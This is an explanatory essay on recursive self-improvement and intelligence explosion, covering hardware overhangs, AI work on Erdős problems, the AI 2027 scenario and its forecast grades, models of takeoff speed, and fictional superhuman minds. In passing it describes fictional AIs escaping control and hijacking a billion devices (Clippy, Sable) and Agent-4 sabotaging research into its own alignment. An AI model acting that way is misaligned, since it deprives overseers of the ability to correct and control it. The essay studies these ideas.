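Distance also adds delay. A signal in optical fibre takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres, enough time for a chip to run through tens of millions of cycles. This is why companies train large models on chips placed close together in the same building. Clippy's devices are spread around the world, and Branwen allows several hours for each exchange of what they have learned. If each exchange took three hours, there would be time for 16 in the two days of training before Clippy2, while an ordinary large training run makes tens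 of thousands of updates.

Branwen's answer is that Clippy has learned to take very big steps. Research since 2022 gives this a little support. With DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, distant groups of machines train separately for hundreds of steps before they compare results. But those machines are properly equipped computers with one owner, and a billion hijacked phones and cameras would be much harder to coordinate.

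### Faster or cleverer

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguished a speed explosion, a rapid growth in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion. He imagined a society of software minds whose hardware keeps improving. If the new hardware speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the only change they can notice is that the outside world appears to slow down. If it runs additional minds instead, none of them becomes smarter. A larger society may invent things faster, but Hutter saw no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

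The stories are mostly about a third case, in which the mind speeds up and the world doesn't. Hutter thought such a mind should make better decisions because it has more time to think between events. But it also gets less new information per thought, and he suspected there is a limit to how much thinking harder about the same facts can achieve. Clippy and Sable largely avoid this limit because their stories have them work on code and mathematics, where the facts are already inside the machine.

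There may also be a limit to how much smarter extra computing power can make an AI. In noughts and crosses, a simple program already plays perfectly, so a larger one can't do better. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it would take so much computing power that programs can keep improving as long as they get more. How much a thousandfold increase would help depends on which of these games real life resembles. Hutter doubted that humans are close to the limit, though he said he could not rule it out.

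A case from January 2026 shows the difference between speed and ability. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that an OpenAI model had solved one of the hundreds of open questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, was more impressed by how quickly people could now draft and revise a paper, and noted that many of these questions had stayed open because nobody had seriously tried them. A system that works through a long list of neglected problems can solve an impressive number of them without being able to solve harder problems than before. That was a fair reading in January, but AI systems began to solve the harder problems later in the year.

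### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of existing computers that new software could use immediately. It builds up when hardware improves faster than the software needed to make the best use of it. Once someone writes that software, capability jumps because no new computers have to be built first.

Training itself creates a modest overhang. A language model needs about six operations per parameter for each token it trains on, and about two for each token it writes. If a company trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same chips could write about 30 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, enough for some 35,000 copies that each write 100 tokens a second. In practice the number would be lower, because chips do less useful work per second when writing than when training. But a company that has just trained its first human-level system would still own enough hardware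 to run thousands of copies of it immediately.

Better methods have a similar effect. If someone finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, every chip immediately becomes ten times as useful for training such models. Branwen counts at least six overhangs that Clippy2 has gone through, but stretches the term to cover repairs to a faulty design and falling costs as well as spare machines. The billion devices are an overhang in the strict sense, because they existed before Clippy did and were powerful enough to run it.

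The size of today's overhang is debatable. AI companies keep their best chips busy, so they have no large idle stock for a better program to use. But they can reassign busy chips, and a company might well move most of its machines to a system that earned more money or made more discoveries. An overhang also gives only a one-time gain, like any delivery of new computers.

### Sable's problems and Epoch's

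A test that closely resembles what Galvanic does with Sable appeared a year after the book. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, published on 1 September 2026 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduced a set of 68 Erdős problems, all unsolved at the time. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who keeps the catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them because they seemed hard and important. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours, and an offline library of mathematics papers but no internet access.

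Epoch ran five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, in 15 and 16 hours, almost exactly the length of Sable's night. The other four models had the same budget and solved none, so the choice of model decided whether there was any result.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) also report that further, less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets, brought the total to five.

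| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It asks how small the largest number in a set of positive whole numbers can be, for a given count of numbers, if every selection from the set must have a different total, as happens with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Erdős believed that the largest number could be smaller than in the powers of two by at most a constant factor, and Astra found that there is no such constant. Astra needed more than the fixed budget for this, as it did for problems 548 and 571, so longer reasoning helped.

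Repeated attempts helped less than the simple calculation suggests, because the chance of success varies so much between problems. Astra solved two of the problems on every attempt, so one attempt at each would have been enough. It tried another 56 problems two to five times each, 172 attempts in all, without solving any. If each of those attempts had a 1% chance of success, 172 failures in a row would happen about 18% of the time, so a chance that small is quite possible. With a 3% chance, it would happen about once in 190 times. Astra would therefore have needed far more attempts, or a better idea, to solve most of the problems on the list.

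The five solutions cost over $220,000 across all attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom compare this with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, the cost of 68 attempts at $300 each. But they explain that Epoch had used the wrong prices for Astra, and that attempts which ran to the limit had cost between $545 and $572. The run probably cost closer to $37,000. Getting two and a half times as many solutions therefore cost six to eleven times as much.

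Sable's night of computing is not extravagant compared with these figures. It uses 3.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $6.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The 6.5% spent on mathematics would cost about $416,000, roughly twice what Epoch spent. The comparison is loose because Epoch paid for tokens rather than chips, but for sums of this size Sable solves a few problems and Astra solved five. A real system could readily do the mathematics that Sable admits to without any shared mind.

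Astra may also be more capable than the runs show. Epoch notes that a model can find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. When another OpenAI model settled a famous Erdős problem about distances between points in May 2026, the proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

Google DeepMind had already tried a more elaborate approach with AlphaProof Nexus, which runs several agents in parallel and uses an algorithm to coordinate their search. It solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each, according to the Russian report *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026). A much simpler agent, which alternates between writing a proof and checking it, later solved the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest. The extra organisation seems to have saved money more than it added ability. Adamczewski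 and Bloom point out that the nine statements belong to only seven problems, and that the system clearly settled just four of those.

In another comparison, the project First Proof (2026) gave five systems ten research problems in October, all with known solutions of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as its base model and spends far more compute, solved nine for $1,888, or 52 times the cost for two more problems. The extra compute clearly improved on a good model's results, but it did not make up for a weak model. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 spent about $2,000, and all its answers contained major errors.

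### October and November 2026

Epoch's results were soon out of date. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs, according to the project's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all of the 372 results in the release came from one agent and one prompt. A single agent can still use a lot of compute if it reasons for long enough, but this looks more like the effect of a better model than of more agents.

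In September, OpenAI also set about 10,000 cooperating agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and they produced a proof in less than four days, according to *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, an article in the Czech newspaper e15. That is close to the 13,000 threads Sable uses for its mathematics, and the run lasted up to six times as long as Sable's.

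The proof also shows that success can be hard to recognise. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code did not match the paper it was supposed to verify. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution and the paper contains something different. Software can confirm that a proof is valid, but a person still has to check that it proves what its authors claim.

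On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the problem on which Sable holds back. He published 17 million lines of Lean code, and the next day two independent groups said they had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

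Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls an older story about the same problem, the Riemann hypothesis. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computers to do it. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much computing power the real proof took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge has not disclosed the amount.

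The result also took longer than Sable's 16 hours. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) describes a 41-day timeline, from 6 October to 16 November, and Alpöge had been planning an attack on the problem since he was a student. By his account, he steered the work to the right setting, and Claude then supplied the decisive ideas and far outpaced him near the end. The result supports Yudkowsky and Soares on what an AI system might prove, but it doesn't show that such a system could do it alone in a night, or that thousands of chips can think as one mind.

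In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Yudkowsky, who regards the proof as a serious warning. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind it should work for anything one can definitely test, including making AI systems better at making AI systems. Understanding AI raises the opposite possibility, that such skill does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming.

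Yudkowsky has a point, because a new AI design can be tested by training it and measuring the result. But this test takes much more computation than checking a proof. Lean can check a proof without anyone training a new model, while finding out whether a promising training method works at full size may take days or weeks on thousands of chips. A system with enough computing power to attempt a theorem a million times may have only enough to train and test a few possible successors.

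## Machines that improve themselves, in AI 2027 and in research

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, is the most explicit account of recursive self-improvement in fiction. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, Lifland is a forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material to make it more readable. The team presents it as a forecast and says the goal is predictive accuracy, but it reads as a story, with an invented company called OpenBrain, a Chinese rival called DeepCent, a spy, a whistleblower and two endings.

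The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that vague forecasts are more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people a specific hypothesis to examine, even if it is unlikely.

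Alexander was blunter about the dates in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and that others on the team expected it later. He suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, in which events move faster than in about four fifths of the futures the team considers possible.

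### OpenBrain's models

OpenBrain concentrates on AI systems that speed up AI research, because it wants to stay ahead of China and its American competitors. AI 2027 measures the effect with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more compute. The multiplier counts only progress from better algorithms, and it includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments.

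| Model | Arrives | Months since the last model | Copies | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Not given | Not given | 1.5 in early 2026, 2 by January 2027 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | About 12 | Thousands | 3 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 2 | 200,000 | 4, then 10 in June and 25 in August |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 6 | 300,000 | 50 |
| Agent-5 (one ending only) | November 2027 | 2 | 400,000 | Not given |

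An earlier model, Agent-0, is an ordinary product trained with 10²⁷ operations. OpenBrain then builds data centres that can train a model with 10²⁸ operations. AI 2027 calls this a thousand times the compute of GPT-4, but it is only 500 times the figure it gives for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵.

Agent-1 writes code very quickly but does badly at long tasks. OpenBrain never stops training Agent-2 and updates it every day. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but its research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile.

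Copies of Agent-2 help make two inventions that lead to Agent-3. One lets the model think in long lists of numbers instead of words, much as Sable does. The other, iterated distillation and amplification, is the story's main mechanism for self-improvement. OpenBrain first gets better work than usual out of a model by letting it think for longer or by keeping the best of many attempts. It then trains a new model to do work of that quality quickly and with less computation, and repeats both steps with the new model.

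DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned this way. The method has mostly succeeded where answers are easy to check. In the story, the models become good enough judges for the method to be used on tasks with no clear right answer. A lot depends on this assumption, because research taste is hard to grade.

Agent-3's 200,000 copies do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. That amounts to 1.5 million coders, about 500 times OpenBrain's staff of around 3,000, but algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast. Research speeds up less than coding because experiments still take time and people still have to help choose them. In June, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies and 25% for experiments, and its research would slow by half if the human researchers left.

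In AI 2027, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and its copies think at about 50 times human speed. Together they do the work of 15 million researchers, ten times as much as Agent-3's copies did in March. The multiplier on research progress rises by more than that, from 4 to 50. Because OpenBrain's compute is growing only at its normal rate, the larger rise makes sense only if Agent-4's better judgement lets it learn far more from each experiment.

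The gaps between models do not shrink steadily, so the acceleration is easier to see if we convert them into ordinary research time. If each multiplier holds until the next one, OpenBrain makes six months' worth of algorithmic progress between Agent-2 and Agent-3, nearly five years' worth between Agent-3 and Agent-4, and over eight years' worth between Agent-4 and Agent-5.

AI 2027 suggests that this could not continue for long. If human researchers would run out of improvements after five to ten years, AI researchers with a multiplier of 100 would reach the same limit in 18 to 37 days. It also says that the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so they might take as little as ten weeks or as long as five years.

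The story splits into two endings in October 2027. Agent-3 has found signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research into its own alignment, and a whistleblower leaks a memo about the problem to the *New York Times*. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, Agent-4 builds Agent-5, and superintelligence arrives by December. In the other, it votes to slow down.

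### How the forecast has done so far

Kokotajlo and Lifland began to grade the story in February 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, they estimated that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 would take 32 months. Takeoff would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

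The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. The story has AI systems scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the story.

One of the weaker results concerned how much AI helps with AI research, the measure that matters most for the self-improvement loop. The authors had lowered their estimate of AI's contribution in early 2025, so their figure for the end of 2025 was close to the one they had originally assumed for the start of the story.

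In a later update, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. Kokotajlo's own estimate was about 75%, which would mean that AI could take over coding in mid-2027. He calculated that a pace of 60% would delay this to early 2028. The group's estimate rose partly because it had dropped some old predictions from the count, including its overly optimistic predictions of benchmark scores for mid-2025.

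These grades are weaker evidence about the loop than they seem. AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores for 2025 and 2026, and AI research by AI only begins to dominate the story in 2027. A good grade so far shows that it extended those trends fairly well. A fixed percentage is also a poor guide to an accelerating process. If AI systems help researchers less than AI 2027 assumes, reality will fall further behind the story when the loop is supposed to take over.

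### A simple model of the loop

We can describe the strength of the loop with *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative research effort is all the work that researchers have done so far. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much AI work, for example by running twice as many equally good AI researchers.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the number of chips stays the same. When software doubles, research goes twice as fast. But improvements also become harder to find, and the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the change in time:

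time for the next doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1) × time for the last doubling

If *r* is 0.5, for example, the next doubling needs four times as much work. The AI researchers work only twice as fast, so this doubling takes twice as long as the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes four months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
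|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 11 months | 13 months |
| 1 | The same | 20 months | 40 months |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 years | 341 years |

With *r* at 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that an endless series of them would finish within 14 months (4/(1 − 0.707) ≈ 13.7), making software infinitely good. That is impossible, so the model must fail by then. By the 21st doubling, the AI researchers would have about three hours to find an improvement, train a new AI model with it and deploy it.

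In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this infinite case. They are more interested in what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the supply of people and chips does not grow. In the simple model, this happens whenever *r* is above 1. When Good claims that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he assumes that *r* is high enough.

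A large jump is still possible when *r* is below 1. When AI systems first take over the research, a company goes from a few thousand human researchers to perhaps hundreds of thousands of fast AI ones, so progress starts very fast and then slows down. The blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a technical note in which *r* is only 0.7 and AI still makes 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation. That figure depends on the note's other assumptions, but it shows that society could face a very sudden change without a runaway loop.

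### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued about the loop in 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Their exchange became known as the Foom debate, after Yudkowsky's word for a very sudden takeoff. He thought a single AI project might find a way to improve itself and overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. His reasoning was much the same as Good's.

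In an article the same year, Hanson suggested that machine intelligence might make the world economy double every week to month, instead of about every 15 years. But he objected to the idea that one project could do this alone. He argued that useful knowledge consists mostly of many small pieces spread across the economy, and that firms buy and copy one another's ideas. A program improving itself in a basement would have to rediscover all of this knowledge faster than everybody else put together.

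Hanson looks right so far about how close the competition is. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but the AI Futures Project found that the leading American company was at most about two months ahead at the end of 2025. Yudkowsky has a better case on the nature of the technology. A few general methods, applied with enormous amounts of compute, have produced models that can do a very wide range of work without anyone having to write in each piece of knowledge by hand.

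Yudkowsky set out his side more formally in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argued that the central question in the dispute is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. As evidence he used the history of computer chips, chess programs and human evolution. Natural selection produced a brain several times larger than a chimpanzee's in a few million years, with no obvious sign that each gain took much longer than the one before. If an outside process can keep making gains with steady effort, he reasoned, a mind that uses its own growing ability to find improvements should improve at an accelerating rate.

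The argument from evolution is suggestive but weak, because we have no scale for measuring our ancestors' intelligence, so we can't tell whether the gains were getting larger or smaller. Yudkowsky was aware of the general problem and called for mathematical models of the returns that people could check against history. The *r* model is a simple model of this kind.

### Estimates of *r*

When progress is steady, researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, *r* is 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this estimate in Forethought's 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They used evidence on software from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured effort by the number of human researchers. They found that software had probably grown faster than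 effort, which puts *r* above 1.

The value of *r* is very uncertain. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a middle value of about 1.2 and a range from roughly 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes four months, an *r* of 1.2 makes each doubling about 11% shorter than the last, and progress in the model becomes infinite after about three years. With an *r* of 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, so progress nearly stops after a few doublings.

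Davidson and Houlden also allow for an initial jump in speed and a limit to how good software can get. In their summary of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, they estimate a probability of about 60% that better software alone would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would squeeze in more than ten.

But counting only researchers leaves out the chips they use to run experiments, which AI companies have also been adding. If much of the past progress came from the extra experiments, research effort grew faster than the number of researchers, and the true *r* is lower. *r* could fall further once AI takes over the research, because the number of AI researchers could grow very quickly while the number of chips does not.

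### Experiments, chips and training time

Most of the compute that AI companies use for research goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A company that automated its researchers might therefore have millions of AI researchers waiting for chips to run their experiments.

Alexander describes this dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Sceptics say that progress needs more chips, and that chip factories take years to build. *AI 2027* argues that better researchers can get more out of existing chips, since about half of recent progress has come from better algorithms. The sceptics answer that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also need chips.

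In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine whether extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, using data on staff, wages and compute at leading AI companies. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a company can replace one input with another when their relative prices change. One method gave about 2.6, which means that researchers could largely replace the missing chips. The other gave about zero, which would make extra researchers useless without more chips.

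The second method assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The disagreement is therefore about whether a small experiment can show what will work at full size. Sometimes it can, as scaling laws show, but some improvements that help a small model do nothing for a large one. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their findings inconclusive.

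Training time is a separate obstacle because a new generation of models can take months to train. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for experiments and training runs, so both could get shorter as software improves. This is possible, but companies have usually used such savings to train larger models, and training runs will get shorter only if they stop doing this. When the AI Futures Project added training time to its forecasting model in 2026, the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs fell.

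AI systems may also improve some parts of the work much more than others. If training a model involves two equally expensive steps and AI researchers make one almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling, because the other step is as expensive as before. Amdahl's law limits the gain from extra machines for the same reason. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. If a program already gets 50% of the possible work out of its chips, its efficiency can at most double.

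They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, and they distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI systems might quickly get better at improving AI algorithms but improve much more slowly at running a business or doing laboratory work. This would be a strange version of the plot, because the machine would redesign itself repeatedly without surpassing its makers at much else.

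Revenue can also help the loop get around the shortage of chips, because more capable models earn more money, which their owners can spend on more chips and data. This already happens, but only as fast as data centres can be built, which is much slower than the loop in *AI 2027*.

### Evidence from 2026

AI companies now publish some measurements of the self-improvement loop. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models as raters, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but such a large rise would be hard to explain as a rating error.

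Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, but Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI systems cannot yet design and develop their own successors without people, and that this ability is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

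Other evidence comes from asking programmers how much AI speeds up their coding. Surveys at Anthropic found a speedup of 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times in April 2026. AI Futures Project notes that the two figures are not quite comparable, because the first is a median for some of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. The research organisation METR found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in its own study, but thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

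Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes coding twice as fast. He thinks that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers once AI makes coding 20 times as fast. The gain would then have to grow from 1 times normal speed to 19 times, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If AI now made coding only 4% faster, which is METR's lowest figure, it would take almost nine doublings, or 44 months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

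Cunningham and colleagues made the most careful attempt to determine whether the self-improvement loop can already sustain itself. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1.

1. The return on research is the same as *r*. They estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples, which makes it 1.
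2. The second quantity is the gain in research productivity when a model improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They estimate 9% since the arrival of coding agents.
3. The third is the effect of better algorithms on the index. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points.

The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. The second number would have to rise from 9% to at least 15% for the product to reach 1, so they conclude that AI progress is not in a self-sustaining acceleration now. They add that the number has been rising and could cross the threshold soon.

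The result depends heavily on the estimates used. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress that the paper lists is tenfold a year, which would raise *r* to about 2.1 if research effort still tripled. The threshold would then be only about 7%, and the loop would already have passed it. But effort may be growing much faster than that. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower *r* and raise the threshold again.

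In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill similarly call their own calculation very loose and a first draft. They don't think any of the reasons to expect an early slowdown are overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The speed of progress may not show whether the self-improvement loop is amplifying itself, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the loop to an epidemic, which spreads when each case causes more than one new case. Cases are few at first even when the disease is spreading, and the loop could likewise be strong enough to amplify itself before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be rapid without self-amplification, for example because research is better funded. The absence of a sustained doubling at Anthropic is therefore good evidence about the present but weaker evidence about next year.

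Also in September, more than 20 researchers published a joint paper on the pace of AI research. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper reports that, in some tentative extrapolations, AI systems are carrying out research projects by mid-2028 that would take people months. That is more than a year after OpenBrain automates its coding in AI 2027. Reaching that point would not prove that the loop had become self-sustaining, since a system that can finish a long project may still have to wait for chips.

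### How long takeoff takes

The stories and the researchers' estimates do not all cover the same span of AI development. Brown's computer becomes a god the moment someone throws a switch, without improving itself, while researchers usually measure from the point when AI can do a particular job. The closest comparison is between *AI 2027* and its authors' later forecasts, which cover nearly the same span. Their median forecasts in February 2026 were only moderately slower than the story, but this is hardly independent support, since the same people produced both.

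| Story or estimate | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell, *The Last Evolution* | From the start of work on F-1 to F-2 | About a day |
| Branwen's Clippy | From HQU's sudden improvement to Clippy2 | About a week |
| *Terminator 2* | From Skynet going online to self-awareness | 25 days |
| *AI 2027* | From superhuman coding to superintelligence | 9 months |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable | From its escape to redesigning itself | 3 years |
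| Kokotajlo's median, in AI Futures Project | From full automation of coding to superintelligence | About 1 year |
| Lifland's median, in AI Futures Project | The same | About 2 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | More than 3 years of AI progress from software alone | Under 1 year, with a probability of about 60% |
| Sceptics, as Astral Codex Ten describes them | A gradual takeoff that has to wait for chips and factories | Decades |
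| Cunningham and colleagues | Self-sustaining acceleration at the present strength of the loop | Does not happen |

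## How authors portray a mind cleverer than their own

*AI 2027* uses a progress multiplier of 50 to show how fast Agent-4 does research. A novelist who wants such a machine as a character must also decide what it thinks and says, but nobody can simply write down better thoughts than they have had.

Vinge ran into this problem as a teenager. In his notes to *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls planning a story in 1962 about the first man whose mind was linked directly to a computer. The scientists in it would try the device on chimpanzees first. His younger sister told him that everything except the chimpanzee sounded dull, so he wrote that part and put off the story he thought was important. Campbell bought the chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!", for his magazine *Analog*, which published it in 1966.

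Vinge never wrote the sequel about a human, but he once tried "something similar". Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge took this as advice to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise, and he added that they could also be senile.

Campbell had avoided the problem himself in 1932. F-1 and F-2 think in small, exact steps and need Roal for their best ideas, so a reader can follow them. Later writers have found at least five other ways to avoid it.

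### A cleverer chimpanzee

In "Bookworm, Run!", the chimpanzee Norman Simmons has a brain that works together with a distant computer. His makers forget to disconnect this computer from the one that holds all the US government's files. The files normally supply about 10¹⁰ bits a day. In six weeks, Norman takes everything they contain, almost 10¹⁵ bits, which would have taken about 270 years at the normal rate.

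Vinge shows the change by interrupting Norman's thoughts. When Norman sees a light aircraft, the sentence turns into a list of its seating, cargo limit and top speed. When he panics, he gets a secret report on cryptography that he doesn't want. Later he travels too far from his computer, and missile coordinates, factory inventories and scraps of *Tarzan* run together until the text is only digits, which very effectively portrays a mind breaking down. The 15-mile limit is hard to believe, since a signal at light speed covers that distance in about 80 microseconds and a nerve impulse lasts more than ten times as long.

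This method lets the reader see the larger mind from the inside and compare it with the smaller one. Norman is easy to follow because he has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old and takes his escape plans from adventure stories. But most of what the computer adds is memory, which an author can imitate with a reference book. The general in charge of the hunt asks what a human would become with the same equipment, and Vinge ends the story without showing the answer.

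Daniel Keyes reached a similar limit in *Flowers for Algernon* (1959), where an operation raises Charlie Gordon's intelligence. Charlie's diary starts out misspelt and becomes fluent, so the reader sees him improve. This works until Charlie writes as well as Keyes, after which Keyes has to have Charlie tell the reader how clever he is.

### An empty Earth

Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* does not portray the superhuman minds. A few people have spent up to fifty million years in stasis, inside fields where no time passes, and come out to find that everyone else has gone. Then somebody murders one of their leaders. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, describes the book as two linked locked-room mysteries, one about the murder and one about the disappearance of the human race. The suspects' theories about the disappearance include ecological collapse, nuclear war and aliens.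 One character instead extrapolates technical progress to the point where people can increase their own intelligence, and concludes that we could not understand their later goals.

The characters entered stasis for different reasons, and some know more than others about the last years before the disappearance. According to Ramshackle Vampire's *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), a group of slightly enhanced people in the early twenty-third century learns to distil antimatter from the Sun and to build a time machine. Two years later, a slightly cleverer group finds both projects boring. We can understand the projects and imagine how much they would matter to us, so the boredom suggests how far apart the groups are. Vinge doesn't have to invent what the cleverer people did instead.

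The weakness of this method is that extinction would also leave an empty planet. Ramshackle Vampire points out that Vinge seems to favour the idea that humanity moved on to something higher but never confirms it. Stephens says the novel rejects the catastrophes because humans are too resilient for any of them to wipe out. That is a reason to doubt the other theories, but it isn't evidence that anybody became superintelligent. The detective plot helps to hide the gap, because the reader at least gets a solution to the murder.

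### Shrinking intervals

Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) puts the intelligence explosion in the prologue. Human programmers open a five-billion-year-old archive and follow its recipes, which revives a malevolent superintelligence. The narrator begins by admitting that "even the omniscient viewpoint quails", and after that mostly reports the time.

In the prologue, six months pass, and then a year, before the narration slows to days, in which each hour is longer for the newborn machine than all the time before. Soon each second is as long as all the time before, and the machine breaks into an escaping ship's computers with milliseconds to spare. Branwen's story about Clippy uses units of time as headings to similar effect.

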